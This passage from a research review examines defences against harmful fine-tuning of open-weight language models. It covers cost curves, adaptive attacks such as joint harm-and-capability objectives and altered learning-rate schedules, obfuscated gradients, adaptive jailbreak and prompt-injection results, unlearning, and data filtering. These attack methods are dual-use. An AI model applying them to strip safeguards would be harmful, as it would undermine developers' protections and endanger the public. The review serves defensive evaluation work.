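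*TamperBench* tested whether better tuning would improve the defences by searching for the best settings of Booster and of a version of TAR against a weak attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2 per cent of the data was harmful. Tuning helped considerably in some cases. On Qwen3-8B, it lowered Booster's harmfulness score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, however, every tuned and untuned version scored at least 0.82. The two attacks differed in both length and data, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference came from the extra steps.

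All of these defended models had at most 8 billion parameters. In preliminary tests, larger undefended models were no more resistant. Under one harmful attack, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 and the 8-billion-parameter version reached 0.83.

### Harm and capability against budget

A score taken after one attack doesn't show whether the defence would have failed at the next step or held for another million. Zloczower and colleagues instead propose a cost curve, which plots harmfulness and capability at each checkpoint against the amount of training. The same plot includes an undefended model under the same attack. The horizontal gap between the two harmfulness lines at a given level of harm shows how much extra training the defence requires of the attacker, and the capability lines show whether the resulting model is still useful.

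The undefended lines also show when an attack is too weak to test a defence. If an attack barely affects an ordinary model, its failure against a defended one is weak evidence that the defence works. The lowest learning rate in the table above is a milder example, because even the undefended model took 93 steps there, compared with 10 at the highest rate.

Measuring what an attacker can do with a small training budget requires separate short runs, because early checkpoints from a long run are trained differently. Zloczower and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first tenth of each run, so a checkpoint saved at step 100 had been trained at lower learning rates than an attacker planning only 100 steps would use. They acknowledge that their early results don't show the least training an attack needs.

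In 2019, Carlini and colleagues recommended checking defences against image attacks by doubling the number of steps to see whether the attacker does better. This check is easy to apply to a curve. When the attacker changes weights, though, passing it once is weak evidence that the defence works. On the plateau, an attack doubled from 20 to 40 steps would still look harmless four steps before succeeding. A tester should keep doubling until the run reaches the largest budget the claim is meant to cover. The shorter runs together cost less than the last one. Runs of 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 steps add up to 15,500 steps, or about $155 at a cent per step.

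Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, compress such a curve into one number. They evaluate a model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack and add up

safety(t) × capability(t),

where safety is the share of biosecurity questions the model gets wrong and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. They argue that a model that stays safe for 400 steps is much more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end in the same state. A score taken only at the end would miss this difference.

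But the product can be higher after a successful attack than after a failed one. Suppose an attacked model answers 60 per cent of the dangerous questions and 60 per cent of the general ones. Its score is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A model that collapses and guesses at random on four-choice questions scores 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19, although the attacker has gained nothing. TAR came last of eleven models on this measure, mainly because its capability was low. Low capability is a good reason for honest users to avoid TAR, but it doesn't mean that TAR was the easiest to attack. The integral also averages over the run, while an attacker needs only one good copy. Keeping the two curves separate avoids both problems.

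Few developers publish either curve. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends treating worst-case capability tests under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before an open release. Casper and colleagues found that technical reports for most frontier open-weight models include no tampering tests.

### What a delay is worth

Weak resistance guarantees only a finite delay, but that can still be useful. The value of a three- to sevenfold delay depends on how much the attack cost without the defence. At the highest learning rate in the table, TAR raises the number of steps from 10 to 66. If each step cost one cent, the price of the attack would rise from 10 cents to 66 cents.

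Steps are only part of the cost. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues count only updates in their hitting time and require a claim about computing cost to state any preparation separately. A fuller estimate of what a successful attack costs is

F + cN/p,

where F covers data, labour, preparation and the search for settings that work, c is the price of a step, N is the number of steps in a run and p is the probability that a run succeeds. A defence can raise any of these. TAR raises N, and its sensitivity to seeds suggests that it also lowers p for some attacks. The need to try several learning rates adds to F. An attacker who knew nothing about TAR and ran all five rates in the table, stopping each at 510 steps or at success, would use 844 steps. The same search on the undefended model would use 173. That is $8.44 against $1.73.

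A model with 100 times as many active parameters costs very roughly 100 times as much to train per step, so the search on TAR would cost about $840 and a 3,375-step run about $3,400. These sums might deter a casual user, but probably not an organised group. Nobody has shown that the multiples measured on small models carry over to much larger ones, but if they did, the same defence would be worth more there.

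Because a successful attacker can share the resulting model, the relevant measure of a defence is the fewest resources that anyone willing to publish the model would need to break it, not what the average attacker would need.

A delay also helps more if someone can stop the attacker during it. Qi and colleagues compare tamper resistance with the rating of safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The comparison is useful because the rating specifies the tools and the time. But the 15 minutes help the safe's owner mainly because a guard or the police may arrive, and nobody interrupts an attacker who is training a downloaded model at home.

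*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which concerns decisions to withhold model weights altogether, asks anyone who claims to gain time to name the people affected, list their alternatives, and state what protection society can deploy in the meantime and when. The same questions apply to a defended release. If breaking the defence takes more resources than using an undefended model of similar ability, an attacker will choose the undefended model, which limits the value of the defence. A delay of a few hours is too short for anyone to patch software or introduce new screening for dangerous orders.

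The strongest case for a modest delay is therefore that it could stop people who would give up after one failed attempt and developers who might remove safeguards by accident. For deliberate attackers, a claim written like the rating on a burglar-resistant safe would state the model, the permitted methods, the number of attempts and the money spent. Based on the table, TAR's claim would cover standard fine-tuning at five learning rates, with three attempts at each, up to a limit of about 66 steps, which cost less than a dollar.

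## Attacks chosen to fit the defence

A claim that covers standard fine-tuning at five learning rates does not cover attacks designed by someone who has read how the defence works. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model. If the defender later changes the defence, the attacker may adapt again, so earlier tests no longer count.

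### Hidden gradients

Most attacks on image classifiers follow a gradient. Athalye and colleagues, who studied these attacks, use the term obfuscated gradients for defences whose design leaves the attacker without a useful gradient, even though images that fool the classifier still exist within the permitted range. The gradient can be unusable because part of the calculation, such as a rounding step, has no slope, because the defence adds randomness, or because it runs so many computations in a row that the gradient becomes too small or too large.

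Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences presented at a 2018 conference as robust to attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks broke six of these seven completely and one partially, within the limits on image changes set in each defence's paper.

One of the six defences replaced each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, like the marks on a thermometer. Its developers reported 50 per cent accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, and accuracy fell to zero. The developers had also reported 80 per cent accuracy when they combined the encoding with adversarial training. The new attack cut this to 30 per cent, below the 47 per cent that adversarial training achieved alone. The encoding had weakened the attacks used in training, so the network had learned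 to resist only weak ones.

Adversarial training itself survived. The new attacks sometimes succeeded against it, but no more often than its developers had said they would.

The plateau from earlier shows the same distinction for weights. The loss 1/(1 + eˣ) and the version that levels off at 0.9 have the same small slope at x = −6. On the original curve, an attacker who jumps 10 units downhill reaches a loss of 0.018, so the small gradient was only hiding the harmful weights. The same jump on the other curve leaves the loss near 0.9 because there are no harmful weights in that direction.

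Some of the defences described above closely resemble the obfuscated ones. In Gradient Immunity, the harmful loss still has a slope, but the gate makes the ordinary gradient calculation return zero. SpecDef makes some curvatures so large that training becomes unstable, but a change of variables in the weights removes the problem. Athalye and colleagues used a similar change of variables against exploding gradients. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues considered making gradients too noisy to estimate, but rejected the idea because Athalye and colleagues had already shown that such defences are easy to defeat.

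The analogy is limited because an image defence can in principle remove every misleading image within the permitted range, while a developer who releases weights usually can't remove every harmful setting of them. The developer therefore has to make every route to those settings difficult, including routes that ordinary gradient descent would not take.

### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence is hiding gradients, and two of them apply well to fine-tuning defences. One is that attacks without access to the gradient do better than attacks with it. This should not happen if the gradient is useful, because an attacker with full access has strictly more options. SEAM shows something like this. Harmful fine-tuning mostly failed to produce a model that was both harmful and capable, but a weight edit that needed no harmful gradient usually succeeded.

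Another sign of a weak attack is that it fails even with no limit on the changes it may make. An unlimited attack on an image classifier should always succeed, since it can replace the whole picture. An attacker with unlimited training can likewise replace every weight. If a very long run never produces a harmful and capable model, the tester should first suspect the attack. The failure may still support a claim about how much training an attack needs, but only for that method.

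A defence can hide gradients without showing any of these five signs, according to Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. They write that researchers had nonetheless begun to treat the signs as a sufficient test. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list might not cover every case.

### The same mistake with language models

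Researchers repeated this mistake when they moved from images to language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to give harmful answers) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in text the model reads). Most of the developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12. Against one defence that trains a model to ignore injected instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2 to 96 per cent.

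A test of a defence called MELON gives a rough measure of how much knowing the defence helps an attacker. MELON runs the model a second time with a different task and looks for actions that occur in both runs. An automated search succeeded 76 per cent of the time with no knowledge of this mechanism and 95 per cent with full knowledge. Most of the attack's success therefore came from the search itself, and knowing the mechanism removed most of the remaining protection.

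These attacks change prompts rather than weights, so they are not evidence against any particular fine-tuning defence. They do show that the developers' own tests, which mostly used fixed lists of prompts or general-purpose attacks with small budgets, predicted very little about how a defence would hold up against attacks designed for it.

Nasr and colleagues also conclude that training against a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalise. They make an exception for methods that search for new attacks during training, but only for the kinds of attack included in the search. TAR and PATCHER run new attacks during training, and their results are consistent with this. Both resisted attacks that were much longer than those simulated in training, but some attacks with a different schedule, adapter or loss succeeded.

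### What the attacker can change

Each defence rests on assumptions about how the attacker will train, and an adaptive attacker looks for one to break:

- Duration: most of the defences that Zloczower and colleagues tested weakened when the attacker kept training.
- Objective: the defender may assume that the attacker minimises harmful loss alone, but the attacker can also reward capability or use a different loss.
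- Schedule: the defender may simulate one pattern of learning rates, while the attacker can use another.
- Optimiser: optimisers that estimate curvature often did better than Adam against earlier defences.
- Which parameters move: *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* notes that developers had designed most defences of this kind, including Vaccine and Booster, with low-rank adapters in mind, and finds that they gave little protection against full fine-tuning.
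- How the weights are written: an attacker can turn a model defended with SpecDef into a deeper one that gives the same outputs and trains normally.
- Whether the attacker trains at all: Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, got models defended with TAR and SEAM to comply with harmful requests without any fine-tuning.

A change of this kind is adaptive only if the attacker chooses it because of the defence. For example, an attacker might train for capability because the defence is supposed to destroy it. Trying another random seed doesn't count, because it is good practice against any model.

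### Training for harm and capability together

The May 2026 version of the paper by Zloczower and colleagues reports an attack of this sort. A successful attacker needs a model that is both harmful and capable, so they made both aims part of the training objective. In general form, the attacker minimises

H(θ) + μC(θ),

where μ sets how much capability counts. With g_h and g_c for the gradients of the two losses, a small step of size η changes capability loss by about

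−η(g_h·g_c + μ‖g_c‖²).

Defences such as SEAM are designed to make g_h·g_c negative, so that harmful training raises the capability loss. The added term counteracts this. It is small at release, when g_c has a small norm, but grows as the model gets worse.

Suppose the answers become more harmful as x + y rises, while the capability loss is ½x². Each harmful step adds 0.1 to both x and y. After ten steps from zero, x + y is 2 and the capability loss is 0.5. Now suppose the attacker also trains for capability, which halves x at each step before the harmful update adds 0.1 to x and y. Then x never exceeds 0.2 and the capability loss never exceeds 0.02, but y keeps rising, and x + y reaches about 2 after 18 steps. The attacker needs eight more steps to make the answers about as harmful, but keeps nearly all of the capability.

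The attack works in this example only because harmfulness can increase through y. If harmfulness depended on x alone, x could never pass 0.2 and the two aims would limit each other. A self-destructing defence would therefore have to ensure that increasing harmfulness damages the model along every route the attacker has the resources to take. Opposing the two gradients at the released weights doesn't ensure this.

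The effect of the joint objective on defences that suppress the harmful gradient is less clear. Training for capability moves the weights even where the harmful gradient is close to zero, so the model may leave the point where the defender established the protection, which could help the attacker. But with Adam, as noted for Booster, harmless examples can also keep a small harmful gradient to a small share of the update, which could slow the attack.

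Zloczower and colleagues used the joint attack on six defences: Vaccine, VAA, Booster, CTRAP, SDD and sharpness-aware unlearning. They tested every defence except sharpness-aware unlearning on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used a classifier to measure the share of harmful answers to about 18,000 new harmful requests. That share rose by between 20.0 and 73.8 percentage points, while capability mostly stayed stable.

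### Changing only the schedule

A second attack in the May version kept the ordinary harmful objective and changed only the learning-rate schedule. Local protections are vulnerable to this because the learning rate determines how quickly a run can leave the region they protect. Doubling the longest step halves the number of steps that a neighbourhood guarantee is sure to cover.

An attacker can also vary the learning rate during fine-tuning. Training leaves a minimum when the rate exceeds a threshold that depends on the minimum's sharpness, so a constant rate high enough to leave the defended minimum may also overshoot every equally sharp minimum beyond it. A schedule avoids this problem by starting with a high rate to leave the defended minimum, then lowering it to settle in another. Changing the schedule also changes the trajectory from the first update, so a defence trained on simulated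 attacks with one schedule is not guaranteed to work against another.

Zloczower and colleagues reported this attack only on SDD. That is an odd test of the explanation, because SDD doesn't try to establish a flat region or a minimum that the attacker has to leave. A successful attack on SDD therefore provides little evidence about defences that do.

### How much the added objective contributed

The main table of the May version doesn't include the same attack without the capability term, so some or all of the increases in harmfulness could have come from ordinary harmful training.

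The appendices add only a little evidence. One includes the matched comparison, but only for a single model defended with Vaccine, and it measures the model's loss instead of its answers. Another repeats the attack from each defence's original paper. Zloczower and colleagues argue that if a defence withstands that attack but fails against the joint one, the adaptation must be responsible. CTRAP seems to fit this pattern, since its harmfulness rose by at most 0.075 under the published attack and by at least 0.200 under the joint one.

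But the two attacks on CTRAP differed in much more than the objective. In four of the six published attacks, including the one on CTRAP, only a tenth of the training data was harmful, so these attacks already rewarded something besides harm. They were also generally smaller than the joint attack. Any of these differences might explain why the joint attack did more damage.

Three of the defences had already failed against their own published attacks. With VAA, harmfulness rose by 0.439 to 0.684. With sharpness-aware unlearning, it rose by 0.675, but this says little about the defence, because the researchers tested a released model that had unlearned hazardous biology and asked it about harmful subjects in general. (They later rebuilt this defence to protect refusals.)

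SDD is the most informative case because its published attack used only harmful data. Harmfulness rose by 0.570, 0.689 and 0.785 on the three models. The last increase is larger than any from the joint attack, and the range is about the same as with the changed schedule. Average capability changed by less than 0.02 on each model, although SDD is supposed to make harmful training damage the model. SDD's developers had reported a large drop, so the version that Zloczower and colleagues trained may have been weaker. The attacker needed neither the joint attack nor the changed schedule, at least against that version.

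The main text of the October 2026 version no longer includes the joint objective or the changed schedule. It relies on longer training on harmful data alone, which was usually enough, and it adds attacks on undefended copies for comparison. The October attack used nearly as many harmful examples as the joint attack, so training on harmful data probably accounts for much of the May result. But the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because the judges and some of the defended models differ.

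Rewarding capability may matter most where harmful training alone damages the model. In the October tests, Qwen3 with VAA lost almost half of its accuracy. To find out whether the joint objective prevents this loss, someone would have to attack two copies of the model with the same harmful examples and reward capability in only one.

### What an adaptive test needs

*TamperBench* describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation", in which papers use different attacks, threat models and measures. A shared benchmark makes results comparable, but its attacks are public, so developers can fit later defences to them. An adaptive test has to start from the finished defence. The developer should publish the weights, the code and a specific claim, and the testers should list the defence's assumptions about the attacker and try to break each one.

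As a control for each change, testers should also run the unchanged attack on the defended model, in addition to attacking an undefended copy. This shows whether the change contributed anything. For a joint objective, they should run the attack with and without the capability term, using the same harmful examples and the same number of passes through them.

Athalye and colleagues oppose artificial limits on the attacker's computing power. They argue that a defence is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. Fine-tuning defences are often meant only to delay attackers, so tests still need to measure how much compute an attack takes. Testers can search with a lot of compute and then report the successful attack that needed the least, including the compute used to find it. Nasr and colleagues would not consider a defence secure if it could be broken in a day on a GPU cluster,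 though needing that much compute might deter a hobbyist.

Testers should report results for the strongest attack, not the average one. Athalye and colleagues recommend scoring each image by the attack that does best on it. Similarly, an attacker who trains several copies of a language model can ask them all the same question and keep the best answer, though this requires storing and running every copy. A tester should therefore report how well the best single copy does and how well the attacker does by taking the best answer across copies.

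Both people and programs should attack the defence. In one part of their tests, Nasr and colleagues found that automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of cases, while human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. They advise developers to try to break their own defences, since developers are often best placed to know the weak points. PATCHER's developers did some of this and found that changing the attacker's loss removed almost all of the defence's advantage. Human checks of the answers are also useful, because automated judges make mistakes that an attack can exploit.

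A defence that passes all these tests may still fail against an untried attack. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender must show that none does. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

Surviving a test is stronger evidence that a defence is sound when the test breaks more of the weak defences. Suppose one new defence in ten is sound and no test breaks a sound one. If a test breaks 90 per cent of the weak defences, a defence that survives has a 53 per cent chance of being sound. If the test breaks only 30 per cent of them, the chance is 14 per cent, barely above the 10 per cent chance before the test.

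## Whether removing the capability protects for longer

In most of the experiments so far, the defended model already had the capability the attacker wanted, and the defence tried to block access to it. In the May 2026 version of their paper, Zloczower and colleagues conjecture that an attacker can undo any such defence as long as the capability remains in the model. Durable protection would then require removing the capability, which they consider prohibitively expensive at present. Removal would weaken the third premise of the earlier argument, that the attacker can reach harmful and capable weights.

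The conjecture is hard to test as it stands, because an attacker with an unlimited budget can also undo removal by teaching the model the capability again. A more useful version is that restoring a blocked capability takes less training than teaching it to a similar model that never had it.

The main text of the October version leaves out the conjecture. The attacks in that version can't show that removing the capability would have protected models for longer, because every model attacked already had it. Kuo and colleagues provide more direct evidence that current defences leave the capability in place, since the TAR and SEAM models they tested complied with harmful requests without any fine-tuning.

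### What unlearning leaves behind

Unlearning often only suppresses the knowledge it is meant to remove. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports relearning attacks on 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. After modest training, two of them regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on biology and cybersecurity questions. Some others regained little, but unlearning had already severely damaged their general behaviour.

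Two models can also perform equally poorly on the forgotten material at release but relearn it at different speeds. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares models with nearly identical accuracy on this material before a relearning attack. Those whose unlearning also targeted minor components of the internal representations scored lower on it after the attack.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest test of the conjecture in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a bilingual model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and an English-only model of the same design. Korean stood in for the dangerous capability. They trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. They also trained a randomly initialised model to copy the same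 predictions.

All three models then received up to 500 steps of training on Korean, at several learning rates. The bilingual model regained its Korean quickly, while the fresh model learned it about as slowly as the English-only one. A similar experiment with arithmetic gave the same result. A defender therefore can't judge from the model's answers at release how long protection will last.

Lee and colleagues propose this kind of copying, or distillation, as a way to make unlearning last. The defender first suppresses the capability with an existing unlearning method, then trains a fresh model to match the suppressed model's predictions. The fresh model learns the wanted behaviour without inheriting the weights in which the old knowledge survives. In their tests, the distilled models relearned the capability much more slowly than the models they were distilled from, in some cases almost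 as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

How well distillation works depends on the quality of the teacher. It helped less with an arithmetic teacher that had kept only 62 per cent accuracy on the wanted problems than with the best one, which had kept 80 per cent. *DUET* (2026) reports a worse failure, in which a student that copied a teacher damaged by excessive unlearning lost much of its general knowledge and still hadn't properly forgotten the target material.

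Training a fresh model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. Their method, UNDO, starts the repair from

θ = (1 − α)θᵤ + αβN,

where θᵤ is the unlearned weights, N is random noise, α sets how much of the old weights to erase and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.2 plus 0.06 times a random number. A larger α made relearning slower but the repair more expensive. At its strongest setting, UNDO roughly matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80 per cent of the computing power.

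These results come from very small models. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2-2B, UNDO also slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, but it lowered the MMLU score by 4.9 percentage points. Other methods offered a similar trade-off on this model. Lee and colleagues attribute this result to the short repair, which used only 0.015 per cent as much text as the original training. That is plausible, but a longer repair would also lose much of the saving in compute.

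### Distance and missing information

One reason removal might last longer is that it could leave the attacker further to go. Suppose a defender starts from weights θ_b that have the capability and releases θ₀ after suppressing it. The distance D from θ₀ to the nearest harmful and capable weights can't exceed the distance the defender moved:

D ≤ ‖θ₀ − θ_b‖.

A short unlearning run usually keeps this distance D small, but a model that started from random weights and never learned the material has no such limit. A larger D raises the minimum number of steps an attacker needs, just as a larger radius does for a neighbourhood guarantee.

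Distance was one of the three levers that Rosati, Zeng and colleagues considered, and they thought it unpromising because fine-tuning starts so close to its goal. Removing the capability might avoid that problem by making fine-tuning start somewhere else. But the absence of a limit on D doesn't prove that D is large. Many different sets of weights can represent the same function, and one of the capable sets might be close to the new starting point.

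Some indirect evidence supports the distance explanation. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, studied whether low-loss paths through weight space connect different models. Their results for straight paths suggest that most approximate unlearning methods produce models whose internal workings differ from those of models retrained without the data. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) describes a method that moves the model's activations on forgotten text further from their original values, and its models regained less under attack. This supports the distance explanation for activations, but the explanation may not hold for weights.

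Distance can't be the whole explanation, though. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues described earlier, a model went from mostly safe to mostly harmful while its distance from the starting weights hardly changed.

Missing information probably matters more. The attacks in *Spectral Unlearning* used only a tenth of the forgotten data. A model trained without any of that data showed little knowledge of it at any point in the attack, whereas unlearned models regained more. If a model still holds the knowledge, a few examples can bring back facts that the attacker never supplied, but a model that never learned those facts has to get them from the attacker's data or infer them from something else it knows.

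### Filtering the training data

The most direct way to keep a capability out of a model is to remove the relevant text before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their stronger filter discarded documents containing at least two terms from a keyword list. This removed 8.4 per cent of documents from the main stage of training and 9.4 per cent from a final stage richer in specialised text. The filtered models did no worse on general benchmarks.

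The longest attack ran for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the subjects that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout, more than ten times as much as models protected by circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a finished model's activations on harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change what the filtered models knew about biological threats, so filtering also protects against fine-tuning that would remove a defence by accident.

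O'Brien and colleagues ran these attacks at only one learning rate. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues included the strongly filtered model when they compared how many steps attacks needed to reach a fixed target, and got a less encouraging result. At the highest of their five learning rates, the model passed 60 per cent accuracy after 126 steps on average, compared with 66 for TAR and 10 for the undefended Llama model. At the next highest rate, its accuracy rose only from 40.8 to 47.6 per cent in 510 steps.

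The filtered model isn't a Llama model, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of filtering. The right comparison is with its unfiltered counterpart, but the table gives no step counts for that model. The unfiltered counterpart barely learned at learning rates below the second highest, so the slow progress at the second-highest rate may be partly because that rate is near the bottom of the useful range.

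Success after 126 steps also seems hard to reconcile with resistance to 10,000. The test may explain part of the difference. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the public version of the biosecurity questions, so O'Brien and colleagues excluded items that other models could answer without seeing the question. They had also trained the unfiltered model only until it passed 50 per cent on the public test. If Rosati, Zeng and colleagues used the public version, their attack took the filtered model well past 50 per cent, and some of the gain may come from skill at multiple-choice tests. The attacks may also have used different training text. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat 10,000 steps as a minimum for every attacker.

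A second filtering study, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. It trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters on data filtered by individual token instead of by whole document. The largest filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

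These factors describe how much filtering holds back learning during the original training, and don't mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times as many steps. Rathi and Radford report that filtering was 10 times as robust as a leading unlearning method against adversarial fine-tuning. This is similar to the advantage in *Deep Ignorance*, and it fits the conjecture that a missing capability takes longer to restore than a suppressed one.

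### Supplying what is missing

An attacker who has the missing data can restore the capability, and the computing power may cost very little. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins and their close relatives from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing viral sequences. Every model caught up with its unfiltered counterpart at predicting viral sequences within 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a per cent of the original training. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, the computing power cost between $47 and $79.

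The recovered models also largely kept their performance on other proteins. At 650 million parameters, their loss on those proteins rose by at most 0.026, while they had closed a gap of at least 0.36 on viral proteins. An attacker would therefore have met both conditions for success.

The computing power needed for recovery did rise quickly with model size, and the largest model took at least 30 times as much as one a twentieth of its size. Maiwald and colleagues think this requirement could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. However, they trained only one model per configuration, and language models may scale differently. They also estimate that a single 10,000-step attack on the models from *Deep Ignorance* costs about $50.

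In the cost formula used earlier, F + cN/p, removal may therefore protect mainly by raising F, which includes the price of the attacker's data. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be the bottleneck. Their attack data came from a larger collection of datasets and test questions that cost more than $200,000 to make, and they suggest that gathering enough for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars. Truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble. But viral protein sequences are mostly public, and any attacker who does assemble a dataset can share it.

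The attacker may not need all of the missing data. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter would have allowed. This closed 63 per cent of the original gap between the filtered and unfiltered models in predicting the effects of viral mutations. The filtered model still did worse than an unfiltered model given the same fine-tuning.

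Someone can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered biosecurity questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied passage. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the passage, a person could use that tool without the model. This is a good reply for simple facts, but a capable model may still help someone combine or apply what the search finds.

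### Harms that need no special knowledge

Removing facts does little to prevent harms that don't depend on them. A model can write a threatening letter or a fraudulent email with the same language skills it uses for ordinary correspondence, and no filter can remove those skills without making the model useless.

O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply. This would explain why the best results for removing capabilities are in biology and medicine. Many of the defences in earlier sections protect refusals of all kinds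 of harmful requests, so filtering could replace them for only some of those requests.

### The price of leaving knowledge out

Filtering adds little computation if a developer does it before training a model. *Deep Ignorance* used a keyword list to flag documents and a small classifier to check them, and this two-stage filter took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training. A developer who has already trained a model would have to train it again, which takes far more computing power than filtering, or use distillation, which also takes computing power and has uncertain results.

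Filtering also removes useful knowledge. The keyword filter discarded many harmless documents, and using the classifier in the final stage cut the share of documents removed in that stage from 9.4 to 5.0 per cent. Rathi and Radford found that filtering tokens preserved more knowledge of biology than filtering documents, for the same loss of medical knowledge. But no filter can remove a fact for an attacker and keep it for a vaccine researcher who also needs it. In Rathi and Radford's tests, models trained with token filtering answered ordinary health questions correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model.

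An honest specialist could restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, since filtering, unlike SpecDef, doesn't block training in general. But the easier this is, the less filtering protects against an attacker with the same data.
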